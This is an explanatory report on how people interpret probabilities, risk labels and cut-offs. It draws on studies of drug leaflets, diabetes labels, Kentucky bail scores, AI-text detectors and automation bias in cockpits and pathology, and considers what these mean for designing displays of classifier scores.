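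Decimals make a risk harder to remember. In a large, highly credible study of cancer risks by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall fell with each added decimal place, up to three. They also trusted percentages with no decimals or one decimal more than longer ones. Some longer numbers felt larger too, so 10.455% may worry people more than 11%. The evidence is graded weak because it comes from only one study, but nothing in the reviews favours long decimals. Developers can print a classifier's score to many decimal places, but readers lose nothing useful when 97.38% is rounded to 97%.

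Some heart-risk calculators report a "heart age" instead of a probability, such as 60 for a person of 50. In one highly credible study, people remembered their heart age better than percentages two weeks later. A heart age may also feel more alarming than a percentage, although two of the four findings on that point showed no difference. However, there is no single accepted calculator, so two websites can give the same person different heart ages, just as two AI-text detectors can give the same essay different scores.

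### What "common" means on a drug leaflet

In 1998 the European Commission gave fixed meanings to the words that drug leaflets use for the frequency of side effects. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies that asked members of the public what chance they thought such words meant.

| Word | Official meaning | Average public estimate | Lowest and highest individual estimates |
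|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% and 100% |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 59% | 10% and 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 18% | 0% and 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10% | 0% and 80% |

Only the estimate for "very common" falls inside the official range, which is 10% or higher. The average person took "rare" to mean a chance at least a hundred times as high as the Commission intended. The individual answers overlap so much that one reader can take "rare" to mean a higher chance than another reader takes "common" to mean.

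*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read short leaflets that gave the chance of side effects in either words or numbers. When side effects were described as "common", people estimated their chance about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the numbers did. For "rare" side effects, the difference was about 10 points. People who read words were also less willing to take the medicine, by about 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effects were "common".

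Readers who got numbers still overestimated the risk by 2 to 20 points on average, and in the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% gave the correct figure. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, nearly always with imaginary prescriptions, and questioned people straight after they read the information. The trials are good evidence that the official words mislead, but little evidence of what patients do with a real prescription at home.

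Choosing better words would probably not solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which the terms with the lowest estimates were "rarely" (7.5%) and "almost never" (9.9%). Many of the risks on a drug leaflet are below 1%, far lower than any everyday term in that study conveyed.

### Icon arrays and bar charts

An icon array for a 4% chance is a grid of 100 small figures with four in colour. Some leaflets print only the four coloured figures. Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that the chance feels larger when people see the four figures alone. Without the other 96, readers can't tell from the picture whether the chance is 4 in 100 or 4 in 10,000.

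A full grid makes the chance feel smaller than "4%" or "4 in 100" does, while the four lone figures make it feel larger than "4 in 100" does. The reviewers grade the evidence for both effects as strong. That looks generous for the full grid, because five of the twelve findings showed no difference from numbers. When a full grid was added beside "4 in 100" instead of replacing it, the grid changed neither how large the risk felt nor how much it worried people. Beside "1 in 12", a grid made the chance feel smaller, which partly offset the tendency of "1 in X" to make risks feel larger.

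Moderate evidence from two findings suggests that a 25% chance seems larger in a bar chart than in an icon array. People remember a chance better when the icons are human figures rather than blocks, but the icons' shape doesn't affect how large the chance seems. Scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them doesn't affect this either. Animated or clickable graphics made no clear difference to how people perceived the risk. People did better at arithmetic with a bar chart that had the numbers printed on it than with either the chart or the numbers alone.

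This research doesn't show that a full grid gives people a more accurate impression, because researchers usually asked how large or how worrying a chance felt, and no rating of that kind is correct for a 4% chance. The best argument for the full grid is that it shows everyone in the group, including the people who will be fine.

### Stories, framing and a sentence about uncertainty

Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that anecdotes make a risk feel larger and change what people intend to do. For example, a 5% chance of headaches feels larger if the leaflet also mentions Tom and Jane, who got headaches from the drug. Stories about good outcomes make people more inclined to choose the treatment, and stories about bad outcomes make them less inclined, even though the percentage is the same.

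Framing means describing the same chance by its good side or its bad side. People are more likely to choose a therapy when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. They are more likely to avoid a drug when told that 10% of users have side effects than when told that 90% have none. The evidence for both effects on people's intentions is strong. The maker of an app that checks photographs of moles could likewise print "8% chance of cancer" or "92% chance of being harmless". Printing both would at least avoid swaying the user's feelings with a one-sided description.

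Adding a written caution to a percentage, along the lines of "we cannot predict the future of any one person", seems to do very little. In three findings of middling credibility, such cautions changed neither how large the chance felt nor how much it worried people. The review's tables list this result as moderate in one place and weak in another. The experiments measured how the risk felt, so readers may have understood the caution but seen no reason to feel differently about a 5% chance. The 12 findings on ranges such as "3% to 7%" were contradictory. In one study, a wide range also made the information less credible to readers, but a narrow range did not.

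### From impressions to decisions

It is much less certain whether any of this changes what patients do. Of the 465 findings that Ancker and colleagues tabulate on single probabilities, 282 concern how large or worrying a chance feels, and only 67 concern behaviour or the intention to act. Their summary lists only the "1 in X" format, anecdotes and gain-loss framing as having moderate or strong evidence of influencing intentions or behaviour. Their detailed results also include strong evidence that words affect intentions more than numbers do (eight of ten findings). Several of those findings concern the European drug-leaflet terms, so the result may not extend to other words or to higher chances.

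Most of these studies asked people what they would do, often in an imaginary situation and a few minutes after reading. The reviewers found too little research on how framing affects actual behaviour to draw any conclusion. Few formats have been shown to change decisions, partly because few researchers followed people until they decided.

A case from 1995 suggests that presentation can matter a great deal. British newspapers and letters to doctors reported that a new generation of contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. According to Büchter and colleagues, many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The increase was 0.014 percentage points, about one extra clot for every 7,000 women. No trial can separate the effect of "100%" from the effect of the headlines, but experiments also suggest that presentation matters. Zikmund-Fisher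 and Ancker report that relative differences, such as "doubles the risk", affect people's intentions more than the chances before and after do. People do simple calculations more accurately with the actual chances.

### What the 2021 standards recommend

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration is a group of researchers who set criteria for good decision aids. Two of its 2021 papers contain 35 recommendations about presenting probabilities, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared each recommendation with the findings from Making Numbers Meaningful.

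They found strong support for using pictures that show the whole group and keeping the same denominator throughout. They also found strong support for avoiding words such as "rare", the "1 in X" format and relative risks, all of which can make a chance or a treatment's effect seem larger. Support was weaker for evaluative labels, such as "abnormal" beside a test result, and for setting a number in context. For example, adding the average person's risk changed how people saw their own risk in 7 of 15 findings. Both groups want more research on interactive formats and on how to explain uncertainty.

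No finding contradicted the standards, so a designer can follow them fairly safely. But the standards mostly protect people from exaggerated impressions, and a designer may have a different aim. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best overall, and that the writer should first decide whether people need to remember a number, compare two options or act. People may need to act within seconds on a phone warning about a possible scam, so a format that makes the risk feel larger could be useful.

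### Words or numbers

Many doctors prefer words to numbers. In one survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors gave numbers or graphics in 27% of the visits in which they discussed heart risk.

Some patients want words too. In Moriarty and colleagues' interviews, a 48-year-old man thought "low, medium, and high" was enough, because people "glaze over" when they hear a figure like 63%. Others suggested traffic-light colours, though one woman worried about telling an anxious person that they were "red risk". Most of the doctors found broad categories vague and thought they should give a figure to any patient who asked.

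People who want words alone are usually a minority. Andreadis and colleagues found 12 groups of patients or members of the public whom researchers had asked directly about their preference, and in ten of them most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. The share who wanted words alone ranged from 5% to 53%. A doctor who assumes that patients dislike numbers will therefore usually be wrong, though a website that offers only numbers will still disappoint many people.

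People who ask for "low, medium or high" may want a judgement about whether 12% is a lot, which the percentage alone doesn't give them. That is a reasonable request, but the words used in European drug leaflets don't provide that judgement. "Common" on a leaflet only stands for a range of frequencies, and readers who don't know the range misinterpret the word.

One compromise is to give both words and numbers. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, tested this with 141 Dutch people who had cancer or had survived it. The participants imagined having advanced colon cancer and read about four side effects of chemotherapy. One group read only that a side effect was "common" or "very common". The other group read "common (occurs in 10 out of 100 people)" or "very common (occurs in 40 out of 100 people)". Everyone then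 estimated their own chance of getting each side effect.

| Side effect described as | Average estimate from the word alone | Average estimate from the word and the number |
|---|---|---|
| Common, 10 out of 100 | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| Very common, 40 out of 100 | 74.9% | 53.7% |

Giving the number halved the estimate for the "common" side effect, but people who could see "10 out of 100" still put their own chance at more than 30%. They may have read the number correctly and had good reason to think their own risk was above average, since more than two-thirds had already had fatigue, one of the four side effects.

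Vromans and colleagues had no group that saw only numbers, so their experiment can't show whether the word "common" raised the estimates. In one trial in Büchter and colleagues' review, adding a word to the number seemed to weaken the number's effect. Ancker and colleagues describe a highly credible trial in which adding a word to "1 in X" made the chance seem larger, but they rate the evidence on combined formats as insufficient because the few findings conflict.

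There is a strong case for always printing a number, while the main reason to add a word is that some people like having both. When given the choice, 18% to 54% of people asked for the combination. A designer who adds a word should choose one that matches how readers understand it. For example, "common" fits a 60% chance much better than a 5% chance.

### When the estimate comes from a model

Most of the evidence above concerns the average patient, such as the share of people in a trial who got a headache. A prediction model gives each person their own figure, which could change how people read it. Vromans and colleagues tested part of this by describing two of the four side effects to each participant in general terms and the other two in personal terms, for example as common in "men like you" of the same age group and cancer stage. With words alone, the personal description raised estimates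 for the "common" side effect from 65% to 70%. With a number beside the word, it made no difference. All the numbers were invented, so the experiment shows how people respond to being told that a risk is personal, not how they respond to a model.

Moriarty and colleagues cite a recent review that found too little research to say how doctors should communicate the results of prediction models. Changing the format would not address some concerns raised in their own interviews. One doctor worried that patients would find a frightening score in their online records before anyone had explained it. People who had lived with depression said that hearing they were at high risk of a relapse would not help unless it came with a plan.

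In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026), 15 people explored a screen that showed a machine-learning model's estimate of diabetes risk. They saw a percentage beside the population average, a chart of the factors behind the estimate and figures on the model's accuracy. Several could not tell whether the percentage meant they had diabetes now or might get it later. One asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime, and another did not know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. Without a time span, the percentage has no definite meaning, because a lifetime risk is usually far higher than a ten-year one.

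Participants could also change the patient's weight, age and smoking status and see how the estimate changed. One of them lowered the weight, saw the risk go up and trusted the tool less. This probably happened because the screen changed the weight but left values such as cholesterol fixed, which can produce a combination unlike any patient in the model's training data. Six of the nine people whose scores the researchers compared understood the main display better than they had thought. But the participants were classmates, lab-mates and relatives of the researchers, with an average age of 28, and they looked at sample data instead of their own. The study is useful for finding faults in a screen, but it can't show how many patients those faults would affect.

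In a much larger survey, reported in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024 to imagine six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. In each one, the advice came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The odds that people would follow the advice rather than reject it were 0.84 times as high with AI as with the calculator, and the odds that they would trust it were 0.59 times as high. For example, if 80% of people trusted advice from a doctor with the calculator, about 70% would trust advice from a doctor with AI.

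The survey's definitions may have caused part of that gap. Participants read that risk calculators use simple maths and are easy to explain, whereas AI cannot always explain the rules behind its predictions. They also answered more than two years ago, when fewer people had experience with AI. Even so, people may react differently to an estimate if they know an AI system produced it.

Neither Rossi and colleagues nor Ngai and colleagues compared two ways of showing the same estimate. A developer who wants to know whether patients would understand an AI system's "5%" better than its "low risk" still has to rely mainly on experiments with drug leaflets.

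## How cut-offs and labels change the reading

Readers misjudge the word "common" on a drug leaflet because they don't know what range of probabilities it covers. Labels such as "high risk" on a risk score have the same problem, and they also change abruptly at the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, a case that scores 49 is labelled "low risk" and one that scores 51 is labelled "high risk", although their estimated risk is nearly the same.

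Cut-offs can lead people into two mistakes, together called threshold anchoring here because researchers have not settled on a term. People may treat cases just above and just below a cut-off as different in kind, which some psychologists call the borderline effect. They may also adopt the cut-off a product displays as their own standard of proof. For example, because Turnitin hides scores below 20%, a teacher may conclude that a score of 20% is enough evidence to require an explanation from a student, although the company did not choose that figure as the point at which reporting a student becomes fair.

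### A tenth of a point of blood sugar

The A1c blood test estimates a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. American doctors call a result of 5.6% "normal" and one of 5.7% "prediabetic". In *The borderline effect for diabetes*, Aungle and Langer (2024) used this cut-off to test whether people react to the number or to the label.

Researchers asked 260 American adults to imagine getting two test results that differed by 0.1 percentage points, the smallest step on the test. One group imagined 5.5% and 5.6%, both labelled "normal". Another imagined 5.6% and 5.7%, labelled "normal" and "prediabetic". The rest imagined 5.7% and 5.8%, both labelled "prediabetic". After each result, participants rated how worried they would be and how likely they were to develop diabetes compared with other people of their age and sex, from 1 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

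Perceived risk rose from 3.50 to 4.06 when the label changed, but only from 3.38 to 3.40 between the two "normal" results. Aungle and Langer then used patient records from a Boston hospital to count how many people with each first result later developed diabetes.

| Change in result | Label | Rise in perceived risk | Rise in worry | Rise in share who developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% to 5.6% | "normal" both times | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.4 points |
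| 5.6% to 5.7% | "normal", then "prediabetic" | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.2 points |
| 5.7% to 5.8% | "prediabetic" both times | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.6 points |

Participants clearly reacted to the label, but also to the number, since they worried somewhat more about 5.8% than about 5.7%. Aungle and Langer had not expected this, and suggest that a threatening label makes people more sensitive to small differences. Participants' sense of how much they could do to prevent diabetes was the same in all three groups.

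The patient records show no sudden change at the cut-off. But few people know what 5.6% means, and someone who can't interpret the number may reasonably suppose from the label that experts put the cut-off where something important happens. The survey may exaggerate the label's effect, because each participant rated two results in a row and could compare them, whereas a real patient usually gets one.

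Aungle and Langer go further and suggest that the "prediabetic" label may have helped to cause diabetes, but the records don't show this. Of the patients whose first blood sugar reading was 5.6%, 59 of 2,042 developed diabetes (2.9%), compared with 80 of 1,942 who started at 5.7% (4.1%). The rate rose by more between 5.7% and 5.8%, where 99 of 1,738 patients developed diabetes (5.7%), even though the label was the same. One would expect this if blood sugar itself predicts diabetes.

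Doctors may also treat labelled patients differently. A doctor who sees "prediabetic" may order more tests, and more tests find more diabetes, whatever the patient believes. Advice or drugs would push the diagnosis rate down.

Aungle and Langer tried to rule out a real difference in risk by looking at patients tested before 2003, when the label did not yet exist, and found no significant differences between neighbouring results. But they had only 466 such patients. An even split would put about 117 at each result, and at the later rates roughly three of those at 5.6% and five of those at 5.7% would have developed diabetes, a difference too small for a statistical test to detect.

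Aungle and Langer cite two studies of doctors that give better evidence of the borderline effect in real care. Emergency doctors were 10% more likely to screen patients for ischaemic heart disease, and 20% more likely to diagnose it, just after the patients' 40th birthday than just before it. Patients who needed a heart bypass were more likely to get one if they saw their doctor two weeks before their 80th birthday than two weeks after it. A patient's heart hardly changes in a month, and no screen showed these doctors a label, so they apparently drew the line themselves at a round number.

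### When labels stick and when they don't

Adding a label to a number can change how a reader responds to it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers added "positive" or "abnormal" to some people's test results. The labels changed how risky the situation seemed, and what people intended to do about it, more than numbers alone did. Trevena and colleagues warn that it can be hard to say whether such a change is for the better. If a woman with a small chance of a problem asks for a further test because she saw the word "abnormal", the label may have informed her or only frightened her.

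Real diagnoses also cause alarm, at least at first. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) is a review of 16 studies of people without symptoms who went for screening. Just after the results, anxiety had risen among people who received a label and fallen among those who did not. The two changes differed by about 7 points on a scale from 20 to 80. Three months later the difference was between 1 and 2 points, depending on the statistical model. The people with a label had also received worse news, so the review can't separate the effect of the label from that of the result.

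Other patients hardly notice the category. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* (2017), Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues watched 16 Dutch people use an online risk calculator for heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease. The result page showed each person's risk as a percentage, a count out of 100, a bar and a phrase such as "slightly elevated". Afterwards the researchers asked them to fill in a blank copy of the page from memory. Fourteen remembered the percentage, six the count, five the phrase and only one the advice to visit a doctor.

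Four of the people who got the phrase wrong wrote "small risk" or "light risk" instead of "slightly elevated risk". Their wording is more comforting because a small risk need not be higher than usual. In interviews, Damman and colleagues found that the label "made no real impact" and that people relied on what they already believed about their health. One woman with a 12% risk, which the calculator labelled slightly elevated, said that she was never ill and so did not expect to be at risk.

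Differences between the two kinds of study could explain the conflict. Aungle and Langer's participants compared two imaginary results that were almost the same except for the word. The Dutch participants saw one result, about themselves, and had long-held opinions to weigh it against. "Prediabetic" also names a condition, while "slightly elevated" is vague. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter, but labels probably matter most when someone is comparing cases. They would then affect a teacher with thirty essays and three flags more than a patient reading one letter.

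A label like "high-risk" can upset people even when the risk is modest. Gorman, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The co-development of personalised 10-year breast cancer risk communications*, asked 55 British women to think aloud while reading draft letters about their risk. The letters used four bands, and "high" began at an 8% chance of developing breast cancer within ten years, a level at which 92 of every 100 women will not develop it in that time. Women in the last round of interviews worried that "high-risk" would cause anxiety and wanted the letter to explain how likely women in that category were to develop cancer. Some in earlier rounds wanted the letter to state how many women would not develop it.

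### How points become "high risk" in court

American courts have used risk bands for decades. Many judges receive a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, describes how these predictions are usually made. Statisticians look for characteristics associated with reoffending, such as criminal history, age and employment, and assign points to each. A defendant whose total passes a cut-off is labelled "high risk". Jurisdictions often attach a recommendation to each band, but usually leave the decision to the judge.

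*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used for bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. It had 12 questions and a maximum of 24 points. Totals of 0 to 5 were "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". A defendant who already has a case pending (7 points), has a past misdemeanour conviction (2), has a history of drug abuse (2) and cannot show a settled local address (2) would score 13, or "moderate". If the same person also could not show a sufficient means of support, the total would be 14, or "high". Someone with 6 points would get the same "moderate" label as someone with 13.

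The officers who phoned the judges gave them the band but not the points. Judges therefore knew that a "high" defendant was more likely to get into trouble than a "moderate" one, but not how likely either was. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that Virginia's tool for sex offenders also gives only a ranking. Neither a band nor a ranking corrects a reader who assumes that "high" means more likely than not, and in the breast-cancer letters "high" was used for an 8% chance.

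Two tools can also give the same person different labels. Greene and colleagues mention an Iowa case in which a man's pre-sentencing report listed him as "high-risk" for another sexual offence on a tool with three categories and "average risk" on a tool with five.

### What judges did at the line

Few judges have trained in how a risk tool works, so they are non-expert decision makers. But they know the law, hear other facts about each defendant, decide such cases all the time and answer publicly for their mistakes. If a label sways them, it could well sway a teacher or a patient, though perhaps for other reasons.

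Kentucky provides an unusually good test because the state changed what the bands were for without changing the bands. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges let "low" and "moderate" defendants leave jail before trial without putting up money bail. It made no recommendation for "high" defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, worked out the hidden points for about 131,000 cases and compared defendants just above and below each cut-off.

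After June 2011, judges got the same recommendation for defendants in the "low" and "moderate" bands. They still waived money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants just inside "low" than for those just outside it, although only one checklist point separated the two groups. This borderline effect in real decisions shows the influence of the label itself.

Before the law, judges were already more lenient just below the cut-off between "moderate" and "high" than just above it, by 6.5 percentage points. Some of that gap was probably due to defendants' records, since about 60% of those just above the cut-off had a past felony conviction, compared with 40% of those just below. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Albright attributes the increase mainly to the recommendation, and estimates its effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points after allowing for judges who had not looked at the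 bands before. This is large given that judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants who scored 14.

The legislature's choice of 14 as the cut-off was a policy decision, not a finding about risk. Judges had been waiving money bail in about a third of cases, and Albright calculates that a cut-off matching that practice would have been 4. Judges then moved towards the state's standard, and the share of defendants in the "low" and "moderate" bands released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", and more than half of these defendants were still given money bail.

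Albright doubts that the change came from a new view of the risk. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points at all, so the judge learned nothing new from the "low risk" label. Judges had waived money bail for 66% of these defendants before the law, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright attributes the rise to reduced blame, because the legislature shares the responsibility if a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime. Under the cost rule for thresholds, the probability stays the same but a bad release is less damaging to the judge. Court records don't show whether a judge now thinks it is safe to release a defendant with 13 points or only thinks the decision is defensible.

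The same motive can make people harsher. Albright quotes a school therapist on ignoring a high-risk flag: "you're just going to let them go?" Likewise, a teacher may find a misconduct report easier to defend, or leniency harder to defend, once a detector has labelled a student's work "AI".

Studies from other places found similar effects, though none isolates the effect of the label as clearly. Albright cites a 2018 paper by Bo Cowgill that used the same kind of comparison and also found that a change of risk label affects criminal proceedings. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that non-violent offenders just below the cut-off for a lighter sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The label and the recommendation both changed at that cut-off, so the study measures their combined effect.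 Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail, and they seem to have used the scores less over time.

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, compared court records in Broward County, Florida, from before and after judges began to receive scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. People whom COMPAS rated "low risk" were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been earlier, and those it rated "high risk" were much more likely. These differences could partly reflect other changes in the courts, so this is weaker evidence than Kentucky's. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue in *Code is law* that judges who act on COMPAS's predictions let a company's software make the moral choice of how much risk justifies jail.

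### What a label is good for

Labels can still help. Kentucky's judges set bail in a few minutes by phone and could not have weighed 12 answers for each defendant. Many people also cannot use a bare number. Trevena and colleagues cite a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk, and 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage.

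Labels help non-expert readers use information they would otherwise ignore. In a series of studies that Trevena and colleagues describe, researchers showed people figures on the quality of medical care, with or without words such as "poor" and "excellent". People who saw the words used the figures more. Among less numerate people, the words also reduced the influence of mood, which was unrelated to the care.

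A sharp cut-off can also be reasonable. A teacher either files a report or doesn't, so the decision has to change at some score. If the cut-off reflects how bad the teacher thinks a mistaken report is compared with a missed case, filing and not filing are equally good choices at that score. It then does little harm to treat a 94 and a 96 differently when they fall just either side of it.

Cut-offs cause problems when they reflect someone else's view of which errors are worse, as Turnitin's 20% does, or when people use the label to answer a different question. For example, the cut-off for a telephone consultation about breast cancer is a poor guide to how frightened a woman should be. Labels also discard detail, so a Kentucky judge could not tell from the label whether a defendant had 6 points or 13.

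A label alone works well for a warning that nearly everyone should respond to in the same way, such as "possible scam". It works less well for a detector's verdict on an essay, because one teacher may respond by rereading the essay and another by starting a disciplinary case.

### A number beside the label

Printing the number beside the label is the simplest way to restore the detail the label leaves out. The Dutch participants saw both, and nearly all remembered the number. In Gorman and colleagues' study, some women found percentages clearer than counts, and one briefly misread "five to seven" out of 100 as out of ten. But people can still react to the label when they see the number, as participants in Aungle and Langer's survey did with "prediabetic".

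Showing the cut-off beside the score would probably help more than showing only a label and a score. A teacher who reads "51, just above our cut-off of 50" can see that the case is marginal, which is not clear from "AI-generated, 51%". Displaying the cut-off could encourage people to adopt it for their own decisions, so the screen should also state its purpose, such as keeping false alarms below 1%. A letter can define its categories in the same way, as in "high risk (8% or more within ten years)".

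### The "unclear" band

An "unclear" band gives a classifier two cut-offs, with no verdict between them. GPTZero's "uncertain" label is an example. The band is most useful when the reader has an option between acting on the score and doing nothing, such as talking to a student.

Costs then determine how wide the band should be. Take a teacher who counts a missed case as 1, a needless conversation with an honest student as a quarter, and a wrongful report as 19. Suppose that a conversation brings out the truth in only half of the cases where a machine did write the essay. If $p$ is the probability that it did, the expected costs are:

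$$\text{do nothing: } p \qquad \text{talk: } \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p \qquad \text{report: } 19(1-p)$$

Talking has the lowest expected loss when $p$ lies between one-third and about 97%. (With the same losses, the lower limit would be 20% if the conversation always worked.) Nearly two-thirds of the scale is therefore "unclear" for this teacher. A product that used "unclear" only for probabilities between 45% and 55% would give this teacher verdicts far too readily.

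The band also makes the remaining verdicts more reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-written, the detector flags 90 essays correctly and 99 wrongly. Wrong flags often have scores close to the cut-off. If the band takes in half of them and a tenth of the correct ones, 81 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones remain. The share of flags that are correct then rises from 48% to 62%, though more than a third are still wrong.

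Some readers will still treat "unclear" as a verdict. A teacher may do this with GPTZero's "Mixed" and suspect any student whose essay was not labelled "Human". A middle band can also leave people unsure what to do next. Some women in the "average" band of Gorman and colleagues' letters were frustrated because they got neither reassurance that their risk was low nor specific help. One summed up the message as "go away and watch your diet". An "unclear" result should therefore come with a next step.

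## How the machine's answer pulls the person's judgement

Someone who receives a score or label usually has other evidence too, such as a student's earlier essays or an odd request from a caller. Automation bias is the tendency to trust the machine over that evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which the person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

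### Both errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flight task and compared those who had a computer aid with those who did not. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half the students, the aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid made mistakes but the gauges never did.

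The experiment had 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka gives the averages in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the experiment.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
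| Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | no instructions |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid obeyed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one student obeyed none. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better than those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports the opposite, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, assuming that the students had used it the same way.

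The students went along with the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations that checking takes effort, and that people leave work to a computer much as they would to a teammate, or defer to it as an authority.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a more realistic simulator. When the warning system falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. A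 teacher who sees a detector's score first, and later reports that the prose felt mechanical, could be making the same mistake in good faith.

Omission errors are harder to blame on laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that they often come from the way people reason under uncertainty, and depend on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. When an aid catches 94% of events, the absence of a prompt is evidence that nothing is wrong, so a student busy with a joystick has good reason to check the gauges less often. But the student then tends to miss the events that the aid misses. Alert fatigue is a separate problem, in which the machine does give warnings but people stop noticing them. Someone whose phone labels suspected scams may likewise relax when a call arrives without a label.

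### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Anchoring is the pull that a number or answer seen first exerts on a later judgement. Unlike automation bias, it does not require trust in the source. In Tversky and Kahneman's original 1974 work, even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates towards it. Anchoring also usually produces a compromise between the person's own judgement and the answer they saw. For example, a teacher who would have put the chance that a machine wrote an essay at 20% might say 50% after seeing a detector's score of 80%.

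Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

For this teacher, the weight is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. A teacher who stayed at 20% would have a weight of 0, and one who moved to 80% would have a weight of 1. If the detector's score made the teacher more sceptical and the final answer fell to 14%, the weight would be −0.1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often change results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which hides the people who reacted against the advice or overshot it.

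Giving advice a high weight is not in itself a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that a weight of about 0.5, which means moving about halfway towards the advice, is sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. That assumes the adviser is about as good as the person. If a calibrated detector is much better than the teacher at recognising machine prose, the teacher should move most of the way towards its score, but if the score is uncalibrated, the teacher should hardly move at all. On average, people have moved about 30% of the way towards advice. The paper cites higher figures for computer advice, including 54% for family doctors who received an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

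### Pathologists and the 25% line

Rosbach and colleagues looked for automation bias and anchoring in the same experiment. Their participants were experts: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, most of them with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task on the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI system was a real model that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

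The AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had ten seconds for each image. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the participant had moved across that line to the AI's side. The move corrected an error 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of the 560 estimates), so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

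Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of those 38 changes may be ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart. The evidence for anchoring is firmer because it uses all the estimates. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate 0.55. The AI still influenced final estimates when it was inaccurate, but less strongly.

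Anchoring alone can produce an error that looks like automation bias. Suppose that 20% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist estimates 20%, and the AI gives 40%. If the pathologist gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.44, the final estimate is 20 + 0.44 × 20, or about 29%. That estimate is on the wrong side of any cutoff between 20% and 29%, even though the pathologist never accepted the AI's figure. Similarly, a teacher who reports students above some private level of suspicion could pass that level by moving only part of the way towards a detector's score.

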